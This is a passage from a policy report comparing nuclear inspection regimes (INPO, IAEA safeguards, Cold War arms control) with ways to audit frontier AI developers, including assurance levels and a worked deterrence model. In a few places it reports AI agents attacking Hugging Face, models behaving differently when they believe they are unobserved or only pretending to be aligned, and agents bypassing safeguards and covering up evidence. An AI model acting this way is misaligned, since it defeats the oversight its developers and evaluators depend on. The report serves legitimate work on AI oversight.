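The chemical industry later moved closer to INPO's approach. By 2002 it had replaced the original codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to a reply to the study in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

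### The regulator behind INPO

Inspection alone doesn't explain the difference between the two programmes. Drawing on Rees's work, King and Lenox list several advantages of INPO. It had fewer members, government regulation reduced competition among them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish a utility for ignoring INPO. They conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from outsiders who know enough to judge each firm.

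INPO keeps its work separate from the NRC's inspections. It encourages plants to let the NRC read their INPO reports on site, and it must make sure that utilities report any defect the law requires them to report. INPO itself rarely goes to the NRC about a member. King and Lenox counted two cases in which it had revealed its assessment of a plant to the NRC. But every utility knows that INPO could do so, and the Peach Bottom case showed what the consequences might be.

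INPO and the NRC remain close. INPO helped prepare the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), and the NRC's chair appeared at INPO's conference for chief executives in November 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

### How far AI developers resemble the utilities

Some of INPO's conditions would be easy to reproduce. There are few frontier developers, so their chief executives could meet in one room. As in nuclear power, most people qualified to inspect the developers already work for them. INPO deals with this by borrowing staff from its members and paying its own staff as much as the industry does. The same approach could ease the shortage of evaluators that METR faces. INPO's 2010 budget, which the utilities shared according to how many reactors each owned, was $99 million, far less than frontier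 developers spend on a single data centre.

AI developers are only partly exposed to the consequences of each other's accidents. They know that a serious accident could bring strict regulation for all of them, but nobody shut down Anthropic or Google when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A developer might even gain customers from a rival's accident, whereas a nuclear utility could expect mostly trouble from another utility's.

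The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI is competition. Utilities seldom competed for customers when they founded INPO, so an engineer who visited another company's plant couldn't take much business away from it. INPO says members kept sharing safety information after deregulation brought competition to parts of the industry, and members promise not to use what they learn for commercial gain. That promise would be harder to keep in AI, because an inspector on loan from a rival couldn't forget a valuable training method after going back to their own company.

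Oil companies are more like AI developers in this respect. The official in charge of regulating offshore drilling told the oil spill commission that companies might resist inspections that revealed their technology to competitors. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* raises the same concern and adds that joint action carries more antitrust risk for oil companies than for regulated utilities. AI developers could reduce the risk of exposing technology to competitors by having loaned staff examine only material such as incident reports and internal monitoring, and leaving training methods to permanent inspectors who can't go back to a rival.

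INPO's timetable wouldn't suit AI either. Reactors stay in one place and use a small number of well-known designs, so a finding about one can remain useful for two years, far longer than a finding about an AI developer would. Advice to delay a model may also cost the developer a great deal, whereas advice that keeps a reactor running pays for itself.

Developers also lack the institutions that give INPO's grades their force. No mutual insurer is known to require them to join a safety body, and no American regulator licenses them as the NRC licenses reactors. The founders of the planned AI standards body want to start without government oversight. If that body also kept its findings secret, as INPO does, the public would have to trust a private organization funded by the companies it inspects. INPO's secrecy is easier to defend because the NRC inspects the same plants and can shut them down.

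## International nuclear safeguards

INPO inspects all its members on similar terms, though it may return early to a plant that did badly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, varies its terms much more. It carries out fewer routine inspections in a country with a clean finding. The IAEA reported Iran to the United Nations Security Council in 2006, and Iran accepted stricter terms in 2015.

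Most of the IAEA's inspection work comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States that join the treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and must sign a *comprehensive safeguards agreement* that covers all their nuclear material. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers don't have to sign one.

### Declared sites and the failure in Iraq

Under a safeguards agreement, a state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and declares the sites that hold it. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They count fuel, measure samples, and leave cameras and seals that show whether anyone moved material between visits. They visit more often if the state could turn the material into a bomb more quickly. The IAEA assumes that 8 kg of plutonium might be enough for one weapon. It aims to notice within three months if spent reactor fuel containing that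 much goes missing, but allows a year for ten tonnes of natural uranium, which needs far more processing.

These checks show whether the declared material is still there, but they reveal very little about material the state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while passing its routine inspections. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that IAEA inspectors did not enter on their regular visits to the site. An evaluator could miss an undeclared AI model in the same way.

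The IAEA already had the right to request a *special inspection* of undeclared sites, but it needed grounds for suspicion, and it found none in Iraq's accounts. In 1993 it had grounds in North Korea and asked to see two such sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

### Wider access at short notice

The IAEA could fix some of these weaknesses under its existing powers, but broader access required the consent of states. A committee negotiated the terms in 1996 and 1997. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) documents the process. The IAEA's board approved the resulting Model Additional Protocol in May 1997, and each state decides whether to sign it. According to an IAEA booklet, the protocol's principal aim is to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones.

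A state that adopts the Protocol has to tell the IAEA about its nuclear research, uranium mines, trade in nuclear equipment and future plans. Inspectors can ask to visit any location with at least 24 hours' notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. For certain inspections at declared nuclear sites, the required notice is only two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances, which leaves little time to dismantle anything large.

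Inspectors have fewer rights at a place the state never declared. They start by taking environmental samples, and may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples don't resolve the question. The IAEA also can't use the Protocol to routinely check every statement a state makes, and it normally has to let the state explain a discrepancy before asking for access. Inspectors therefore need a question before they can use their widest powers, but they can raise a new one whenever the evidence suggests it. Apollo's researchers at OpenAI, by contrast, have to stay within claims, models and periods agreed beforehand.

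### Managed access

A state can ask for *managed access* to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a weapon. Baldwin's *A Systematic Approach for Implementing Managed Access at Sensitive Nuclear Facilities* describes this as protecting sensitive information while still allowing an inspection. Under the Protocol, the precautions must not prevent inspectors from resolving the question that prompted their visit.

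Suppose a company has declared a laboratory that uses lasers to separate isotopes for medicine. Similar equipment can enrich uranium, so the IAEA wants to know whether anyone has put uranium through the laboratory's equipment. To keep the laser design secret, the company's staff cover the lasers, turn off the screens and lock away the drawings before the inspectors arrive. The inspectors wipe cloths over the ventilation ducts and the chamber where the separated material collects, and analysts examine the cloths for uranium particles. This lets the inspectors check for uranium without learning how the lasers work. If the covers hid the chamber as well, the state would have to offer another way to check, such as letting an inspector reach under the cover.

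Baldwin, who worked at the US weapons laboratory Sandia, warns that hosts tend to plan such measures too defensively or underestimate how much preparation they need. The same is likely true of AI developers, since a company that waits until the day of a visit to decide what to keep secret will probably hide everything.

The known terms between AI developers and evaluators protect secrets, as nuclear safeguards do. Anthropic keeps some material off limits, and OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security or intellectual property. But neither company is known to have promised its evaluators another way to get the same answer, which the safeguards provide.

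### Fewer inspections after a clean finding

When a state has both a comprehensive agreement and the Protocol, the IAEA can look for signs of diverted material, misused facilities and undeclared activities across the whole country. If it finds none, it can draw the *broader conclusion* that all the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. A state usually goes through several years of extra scrutiny first. In one recent year, the IAEA drew this conclusion for 74 of the 136 states with both agreements.

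The IAEA can then combine its checks in a lighter programme called *integrated safeguards*. Making a bomb from spent fuel requires a plant to extract the plutonium, so missing fuel is less urgent if the IAEA is confident that a country has no secret plant of this kind. Inspectors can then check the spent fuel once a year instead of every three months.

Japan has received the broader conclusion every year since 2004, according to *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (Shimizu, 2026). Under integrated safeguards, an ordinary Japanese reactor has roughly one scheduled check of its spent fuel a year instead of four, plus the chance of a visit at short notice. The IAEA doesn't publish how many inspection days this saves in each country. A regression on its yearly figures since 1980 suggests an average saving of about 176 days for each additional state under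 integrated safeguards, although a similar test using the number of inspections gave no clear result.

The IAEA still monitors some Japanese facilities closely despite Japan's good record. At Rokkasho, where Japan has built a plant to separate plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA and Japan jointly run an on-site laboratory. The IAEA thus considers both how much it trusts a country and how dangerous the material is. It also reviews the broader conclusion every year, so a country can't rely indefinitely on a past favorable finding.

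### Iran's stricter terms

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons. It would also apply the Protocol and let the IAEA monitor items that ordinary safeguards don't cover, such as stored centrifuge parts.

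The Protocol sets no deadline for resolving a dispute over access to a suspected site, so a state can keep inspectors waiting for months. The 2015 deal set a limit of 24 days:

1. If Iran's explanation didn't satisfy the IAEA, the IAEA could request access in writing. The two sides then had 14 days to agree on access or on another way to resolve the concern.
2. If they failed, the Joint Commission, made up of the deal's eight parties, had seven days to advise on what Iran should do. Five votes were enough.
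3. Iran had three days to do it.

The commission had to meet within three days of a request in such a dispute, according to the annex published by the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS. The voting rule mattered more, because it let the United States, the three European countries and the EU outvote Iran, Russia and China. But only the IAEA could start the process, as the Israeli think tank INSS pointed out, so a government with its own suspicions had to persuade the IAEA first.

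The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* objected that experts from both US parties had called for "anytime/anywhere" inspections. The objection has some force, because 24 days is plenty of time to remove computers or small equipment. Uranium is harder to clean up, and the IAEA spent years investigating traces of it at sites Iran had never declared. Digital records are easier to get rid of than equipment or uranium, so if AI developers copied the 24-day deadline, they would also need a duty to preserve all relevant records from the moment an evaluator asked for access.

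Iran could shorten part of the deal with a good record. According to the research institute SIPRI, the deal would reach its next stage, Transition Day, after eight years, or sooner if the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for Iran.

The IAEA never drew that conclusion. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the Protocol in February 2021, after five years, as Hiroshima for Peace records. Iran later enriched uranium to 60%. In 2025 the earlier UN sanctions came back into force after Iran and the United States failed to agree on how to restore the deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

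On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its ordinary safeguards obligations by failing to explain the uranium traces. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety, according to an IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The head of the IAEA replied that a state can't suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September the two sides signed new inspection procedures in Cairo, but Iran took no steps to carry them out and declared them void in November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

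As of mid-November 2026, inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). The IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, which is not a finding that Iran had done so. Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, and nobody outside Iran can verify how much is left. Later in November, Iran's nuclear chief said that the IAEA couldn't demand access to the bombed sites until it condemned the attacks, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

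Iran had agreed to the extra inspections in exchange for sanctions relief, and it stopped allowing them after the United States reimposed sanctions. A deadline for giving inspectors access is no use once a party has abandoned the agreement that sets it.

### The dispute over state-specific plans

The IAEA used to inspect facilities of the same type in much the same way wherever they were. With integrated safeguards, it began to write a plan for each country. It works out how that state could obtain material for a weapon, then chooses checks for each route. Iran had negotiated its special terms, but other governments worried that the IAEA would set different terms for different countries on its own authority.

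The IAEA first used such plans only in states with the broader conclusion, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. When it proposed using them more widely, some governments feared discrimination, since two countries with identical reactors might face different inspections if IAEA officials trusted one government more. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) reports that states, with Russia especially persistent, asked which of them the new approach would cover, whether the IAEA could check all the information it used, and whether its investigation of Iran was a trial run for everyone else.

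The IAEA held seven rounds of consultations in 2014 and published an explanation of more than 60 pages. The IAEA (2014) said in it that the approach stayed within its existing legal powers. It promised not to create new rights or obligations, and to apply the same method and objectives to all states with the same type of agreement. It would base differences in treatment on objective factors, such as a country's nuclear facilities and its cooperation with inspectors. Russia's representative, Berdennikov (2014), called the explanation a "significant step" and said its assurances were important. But at the IAEA's annual conference in September 2014, after the explanation came out, Brazil still wanted a resolution to state that the IAEA must respect the agreements states had signed, and Algeria supported it (IAEA, 2014).

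The IAEA went ahead with the plans, and by June 2022 it had approved them for 133 states with comprehensive agreements, including 63 without the broader conclusion, according to figures from Hiroshima for Peace. A later IAEA report describes changes to the agency's internal procedures to "further ensure consistency and non-discrimination".

The IAEA's reply is convincing on its legal powers but less so on equal treatment. Using the same method for every country can still produce very different burdens, and deciding how well a government cooperates takes some judgement. However, treating every reactor identically would send inspectors repeatedly to countries with many reactors and good records, and leave less time for countries that cause more concern. The IAEA might have avoided much of the dispute by explaining its factors before it extended the plans. Berdennikov said the consultations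 had established that members have a right to know the main principles by which the IAEA inspects them.

### Where companies differ from states

IAEA inspectors get their authority from treaties. A state can reject an individual inspector, but it can't replace the IAEA with a more agreeable organisation the way an AI developer can replace its evaluator. Monitoring of AI developers rests only on their contracts and public promises, unless a government turns these into law.

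If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's board can report it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. No such body exists for companies. The board referred Iran in 2006, and the Council ordered it to halt certain activities and imposed sanctions when it didn't. Enforcement depends heavily on politics, as the second referral shows. The board deferred it three times after the June 2025 finding against Iran, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), and approved it on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to three. Russia and China voted against it. Both have a veto in the Council, so concrete action is unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

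Companies are in one respect easier to control than states, because a government can order a company to admit inspectors, fine it or close its data centres, while nobody has equivalent authority over a sovereign state. This authority helps a joint agreement only if governments are willing to use it and, when members are in different countries, if their governments want the same thing.

Nuclear accounting also depends on material being in only one place at a time, so if a state takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, the store has 8 kg less. But a developer or a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original. Inspectors could count AI chips more easily, as the proposals for checking training limits suggest, but chips leave no trace comparable to uranium dust that would show how they were used.

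## How much intrusion an agreement needs and can bear

The IAEA can ask to see a building at 24 hours' notice, while the White House Accord lets each company choose its auditor and decide what the auditor sees. Most arrangements between AI developers and evaluators fall between the two. The table compares them on the points a joint agreement would have to settle.

| Case | Claim checked | Checker | Access | Control over publication | Trigger | Consequence of a breach |
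|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Anthropic pilot, 2025 | How released models behave | The rival company | API, with some filters relaxed | Each tester published its own results | One-time exercise | None |
| METR's four-company pilot | Whether internal agents could start a rogue deployment | METR | Internal models, their reasoning text and non-public information | METR wrote the report; companies decided which non-public facts it could include | One-time exercise | None |
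| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Six METR employees | Employee-level, with three exclusions | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Ongoing | Bad publicity |
| Hugging Face investigation | What OpenAI's agents did and why | Three outside researchers | Transcripts and messages, over six days | OpenAI could redact; researchers could flag gaps | Incident | Bad publicity |
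| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Six Apollo researchers | Agreed models, records and staff | Redactions, plus the attestation rule | Four-month project | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord | Whether controls work "as intended" | An auditor the company picks | Not specified | Reports go to the company's board | Not specified | No penalty in the text |
| INPO | Whether a plant meets industry standards | About 20 inspectors, many from other utilities | Plant data and two weeks on site | Reports stay confidential; chief executives see all grades | Every two years, or sooner after a bad result | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, suspension |
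| IAEA | Whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use | IAEA inspectors | Declared sites; under the Protocol, other places too | The IAEA reports to its board | Schedule, or an unanswered question | Referral to the Security Council |

In every case where the checker sees confidential material, some rule protects it. The AI cases differ most from the nuclear ones in the last column. Several were done to answer a research question, so there is no promise to break, and where a company has made a promise, the evaluator can do little more than publish its findings. METR's staff at Anthropic may learn more about the company's daily work than INPO's inspectors learn about a plant in two weeks, but a bad grade from INPO costs a utility money.

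Terms intrude little when the company picks the evidence and the check ends on an agreed date. They become intrusive when the checker picks the evidence, looks at how the company works as well as what it sells, and can follow a suspicion beyond the original question. How much the checker sees is separate from how much it publishes. INPO inspects deeply and publishes none of its plant reports, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other limited access in 2025 and published their results. A developer that fears leaks could therefore accept deep access on the condition that only the other members read the report.

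### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence others can place in the conclusions.

At **AAL-1 (limited assurance)**, an audit lasts from a few weeks to a few months and covers one AI system. The auditor gets API access to several versions of the model, can switch off the safety filters, and sees a small amount of non-public information. The auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but takes the company's statements largely at face value and would miss deliberate concealment. The 2025 pilot falls slightly short of this level because it covered only released models and the testers weren't independent. METR's four-company pilot meets this level and exceeds it in places, since METR also studied how the companies monitored their agents.

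**AAL-2 (moderate assurance)** audits take months and cover company practices as well as models. Auditors see samples of training logs, records of computing use and past incidents, and they interview staff from several departments. They base their conclusions mainly on this direct evidence. They could, for instance, confirm that a company followed its own rule before releasing a model, or detect sloppiness or cherry-picked test results. But they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, and they would miss a secret training run.

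METR's work at Anthropic is roughly at AAL-2. Apollo's work at OpenAI is too, but only for its four claims and with interviews limited to approved staff. The Hugging Face investigation is harder to place because it was shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit but relied on the kind of raw records that AAL-2 requires. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 audits to become possible by the middle of the year, so developers are only slightly behind that schedule.

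At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, several auditors work with the company for years. They can examine any system or decision, see inside every model and monitor computing use continuously. They could state that no undisclosed training run had exceeded an agreed limit, and they would miss only extremely sophisticated deception. Auditors at this level can't take payment from the company. METR takes no payment from Anthropic and has ongoing access, but Anthropic withholds model architecture and legally privileged documents.

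At **AAL-4 (very high assurance)**, the auditors assume a well-funded company is trying to cheat. They use tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" and think it may eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

The nuclear systems fit only loosely on a scale designed for AI. INPO is closest to AAL-2, since its inspectors gather their own evidence but don't plan for deliberate deception by a plant. The aims of the IAEA's Additional Protocol are closer to those of AAL-4, since its inspectors look for activity that a state has hidden. The Accord can't be placed on the scale because it doesn't specify what the auditor may see.

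The scale also shows which promises members can verify. An AAL-1 audit is enough for a promise that a released model scores below some limit on a standard test. A promise to finish testing before release needs AAL-2, and a cap on training needs AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 if significant investment began soon.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. A frontier developer can easily afford any of these, so the main obstacle to stricter audits must be something other than the auditors' fees.

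### Why arms control is rare

Political scientists have studied the same obstacle between states. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom let inspectors in to verify limits on weapons. Two rivals that both build weapons often end up in the same position as if they had agreed to a limit, only poorer. The usual explanation for why they don't agree is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but inspections can remove that fear.

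Arms inspectors can learn too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. A workable deal must therefore meet two requirements. The *transparency requirement* is that monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it. The *security requirement* is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would gain by breaking the deal and exploiting what it learned.

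For a state that might arm in secret, they express the transparency requirement roughly like this:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. A secret attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. The cheat gets W if it succeeds and P if the other side catches and punishes it. On the left, S is the value the deal creates for the two sides together, which is the most the other side could offer as a reward for compliance. The cheat loses that reward if the attempt succeeds, since everyone then sees the new weapons, or if it fails but monitoring detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ discounts the future.

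Monitoring never has to be perfect under this condition, because each side would lose something if the deal ended. Without the security requirement, the two sides could always find a level of monitoring that supports a deal. But the least monitoring that deters cheating may be more than the inspected state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both sides can arm and inspect each other, which is closer to the position of AI developers.

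Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, which took years, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could tell the difference. Britain refused to admit inspectors partly because it had let its stocks of war material run low and didn't want to reveal this to France, which it had promised to defend.

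Iraq is a more troubling case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. That is sensible if someone considers the justification carefully, because an innocent company can also have a strong reason to refuse.

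The United States and the Soviet Union solved the problem once. In the early 1980s, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviets refused, and the Americans then realised they couldn't accept such inspections either. The 1987 treaty provided for narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Some violations could still have gone unnoticed, but both sides thought they would detect enough of them.

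Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, and earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, so the trade-off may not have been decisive every time. But the documents Coe and Vaynman cite show that officials on several sides worried about it.

The trade-off is worst when the activity is small, quick or easy to mistake for something innocent, and when it happens near other secrets. Anyone can see whether a company has kept a promise not to release a model before March, much as with a limit on battleships. A cap on training is harder to verify, like a limit on aircraft, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states don't want to give up the civilian ones. Similarly, AI developers won't give up serving customers.

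Unlike Cold War rivals, developers can give the inspection to an evaluator that tells the other members only whether a promise has been kept. Google would then learn much less from an inspection of OpenAI than the Americans learned from inspecting a Soviet factory.

### A worked example

A simpler pair of conditions captures most of this argument for AI developers. Checks deter cheating if

qL ≥ G

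where q is the chance of detection, L is what a developer loses if caught, and G is what it gains by cheating. The developer will accept the checks if

C ≤ V

where C is what inspection costs it and V is what the agreement is worth to it before that cost. The second condition is broader than Coe and Vaynman's security requirement, because C includes everything the developer loses through inspection and not only what a rival might exploit.

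Suppose that an agreement is worth 25 to a developer, in arbitrary units. The developer could gain 30 by secretly training past the agreed limit, but would lose 100 if caught, because customers would leave and rivals would stop restraining themselves. These numbers are invented. The agreement's members consider three levels of access.

| Access | q | qL | Deters cheating (qL ≥ 30)? | C | Acceptable (C ≤ 25)? |
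|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.1 | 10 | No | 5 | Yes |
| Middle | 0.4 | 40 | Yes | 15 | Yes |
| Deep | 0.6 | 60 | Yes | 40 | No |

Only the middle level of access would both deter cheating and be acceptable to the developer. Light access would burden the developer little, but it would still expect to gain by cheating. Deep access would deter cheating even better than the middle level, but the developer would rather have no agreement.

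Suppose the agreement is worth only 10, perhaps because a strong competitor has refused to join. The developer then rejects the middle level, which costs 15. It would accept light access, but light access still doesn't deter cheating, so no level works. If the members then improve the protection of secrets, for instance with the confidentiality-preserving checks proposed for training limits, and cut the cost of the middle level to 8, the agreement is possible again, provided the protections don't hide too much from the evaluator. The probability of detection could fall from 0.4 to 0.3 before cheating became worthwhile.

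Members could also increase what a developer loses if caught cheating. If that loss were 300 instead of 100, even light access would be enough to deter cheating, since a one-in-ten chance of losing 300 is an expected loss of 30. Existing AI arrangements are weakest on this point. METR's access at Anthropic makes it more likely that someone will discover broken promises, but no contract specifies what Anthropic would lose if it broke one. An agreement could deter cheating with less intrusion if developers caught cheating were expelled or lost insurance or government contracts.

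The right level of intrusion also depends on what developers have promised. Skipping one safety test may save a developer only a few weeks, so a modest chance of detection is enough to deter it. A secret training run could put the developer months ahead, so deterring it takes a higher chance of detection. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about nuclear weapons. A limit of a hundred weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few hidden weapons matter much less to a state whose rival already has a hundred.

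If all members accept the same terms, the checks have to be strong enough to deter the member most tempted to cheat, but not so burdensome that the member that values the agreement least would reject them. There may be no level of access that meets both requirements.

### Reducing the cost to autonomy

The costs of inspection to a developer's autonomy fall into three groups, and a different clause can reduce each.

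**Leaked secrets.** This is the cost closest to the one Coe and Vaynman describe. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* notes that AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings, so investors could punish a serious leak. Companies planning a merger face a similar problem. They use *clean teams*, people who may read the other company's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. A safety agreement could say:

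> "Only named members of the evaluator's clean team may read code and training records. They will work on the developer's machines and will not advise any other developer for a year."

Limiting access to specific purposes also helps. When Anthropic stopped OpenAI from using Claude in 2025, it still allowed access for safety evaluation, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*. Technology might eventually replace some of this trust. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets two parties run an evaluation while each protects its own material, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials used only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

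**Delay.** Evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR. That is short for the evaluator, but in a close race even two weeks can seem long to the developer. An agreement could give both sides some certainty:

> "The evaluator has 20 working days from the day it receives full access. If it has not finished by then, the developer may release the model and must state that the assessment is incomplete."

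The time limit for evaluation should start only once evaluators have full access, or a developer could use up the time by handing over files slowly. Evaluators could also begin during training, so that only the latest changes remain to be tested at the end. Delay is also less of a disadvantage to a developer if its rivals have to wait just as long.

**Lost decisions.** A developer may worry that an evaluator will end up deciding what it can build and when it can sell it. The agreement can prevent this by separating findings from remedies:

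> "The evaluator will decide whether the developer has met the agreed condition. If it has not, the developer will choose how to correct the failure. An independent mediator will settle disputes about the evaluator's requests within five working days."

Brundage and colleagues also recommend rapid, independent mediation of disputes about scope, mainly so that companies can't stall an audit. The same mediator could protect a company from an evaluator that asks for too much access. But mediation can't fully preserve a developer's freedom. If members have promised to halt training when a model fails a test, a developer whose model fails has to halt even if it disagrees with the result.

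### What developers and evaluators want

The developers' best argument is that the depth of a check should match the danger. The Frontier Model Forum says developers should choose when to involve outside assessors, and how deeply, based on what is most likely to produce useful evidence given the model, its use, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. If a model is far from any dangerous threshold, an outsider may only need to confirm a few of the company's own results. Closer to the threshold, an assessor might also apply its own methods. The Forum adds that repeating all of a company's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and may be impossible without exposing trade secrets. It argues that outsiders can complement a company's own safety teams but can't replace them.

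In terms of the example, developers want members to avoid the burden of deep access when the gain from cheating is small. That is reasonable, and Brundage and colleagues likewise want access to depend on risk. But in the Forum's account, the developer usually judges how much access is appropriate. It knows the burden best, but it also benefits from exaggerating it.

Evaluators reply that shallow access can produce a conclusion that is true but misleading. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company whose flagship product is well controlled while an internal tool has much broader permissions. An auditor who sees only the product will report that it is well controlled and miss the greater danger. An audit can also mislead if the company changes a filter afterward, or protects its public API but leaves the stored model weights exposed.

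Testing finished models is also becoming less informative. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that models are now so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching. An evaluator who can't rely on a model's behaviour in a test needs to know how the company trained it and how it has behaved in ordinary use.

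Anthropic accepts much of this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company says evaluators need enough access to understand training and safeguards, and the freedom to publish their observations without prior restriction. They should also be able to tell when a test has failed because a model was only pretending to be aligned. Anthropic's first tier doesn't meet this standard, since SecureBio can't publish without approval.

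Evaluators also have an interest in deeper access, which brings them influence, staff and donations, and a leak doesn't harm them the way it harms the developer. Someone other than the developer or the evaluator should therefore set the starting level of access for each promise. The evaluator could then get more access when it finds a specific discrepancy, as the IAEA does under its Protocol. Most of the time a developer would avoid the deepest inspection, but it would still have reason to expect one if its records were inconsistent.

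### Limits of the model

No one knows the values of G, L, V, C or q. Coe and Vaynman assume that both sides know everything except whether the other is secretly arming, but their cases show how badly states can misjudge the rest. The United States didn't understand how dangerous inspections looked to Saddam. Soviet leaders came to see inspections as less harmful when they concluded that their military opposed them mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Some of what AI companies call commercially sensitive may also be merely embarrassing. A short pilot would help a company find out, because it could see what evaluators needed and whether anything leaked.

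According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. The uncertainty caused by a new chief executive at an AI developer might likewise make a safety agreement possible, though nobody seems to have studied this.

The chance of detection is especially hard to estimate because a small team's findings are weak evidence about the areas it had no time to inspect. An evaluator could estimate its detection rate by having a few trusted employees plant harmless breaches, then counting how many its team finds.

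The conditions also leave out honest error. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can miss cheating but never leads to a false accusation. An AI evaluator can easily make that mistake, as OpenAI's faulty automated grader showed in 2025. Suppose each inspection has a 2% chance of wrongly condemning an honest member. With a penalty of 100, this adds 2 to the cost of inspection. The protected middle level then costs 10, which is just low enough for the developer that values the agreement at 10 to accept. With a penalty of 300, false alarms add 6, raising the cost of light access to 11, and the developer refuses. Heavy penalties are therefore a poor substitute for good evidence, and a member should be able to challenge a finding before any penalty applies.

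A developer can also break a promise without meaning to. Penalties won't deter an engineer who doesn't know that an agent has bypassed a safeguard, and the agent may hide what it did. According to METR's *Updates*, AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so developers should treat the tools that record what these systems do as critical to security. Members need checks that find such problems even when no company has a reason to cheat. When a developer promptly reports an honest mistake, the right response is usually to help fix it, since a penalty would teach developers to keep quiet.

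Finally, the model assumes that an evaluator reports every breach it finds. But evaluators who depend on being invited back have a reason to soften their findings, and the Hugging Face investigators admitted feeling that pressure.

Even slight reluctance to report breaches could undo an agreement. If an evaluator with middle-level access has a 40% chance of finding a breach but reports only 70% of what it finds, the chance of exposure is 28%. The expected loss from cheating then drops to 28, below the gain of 30, so the developer benefits from cheating. Deeper access would make up for this but further reduce the developer's autonomy. A contract guaranteeing that the evaluator will be invited back, whatever it reports, would burden the developer much less.

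## Whether a developer's safety record should set its terms

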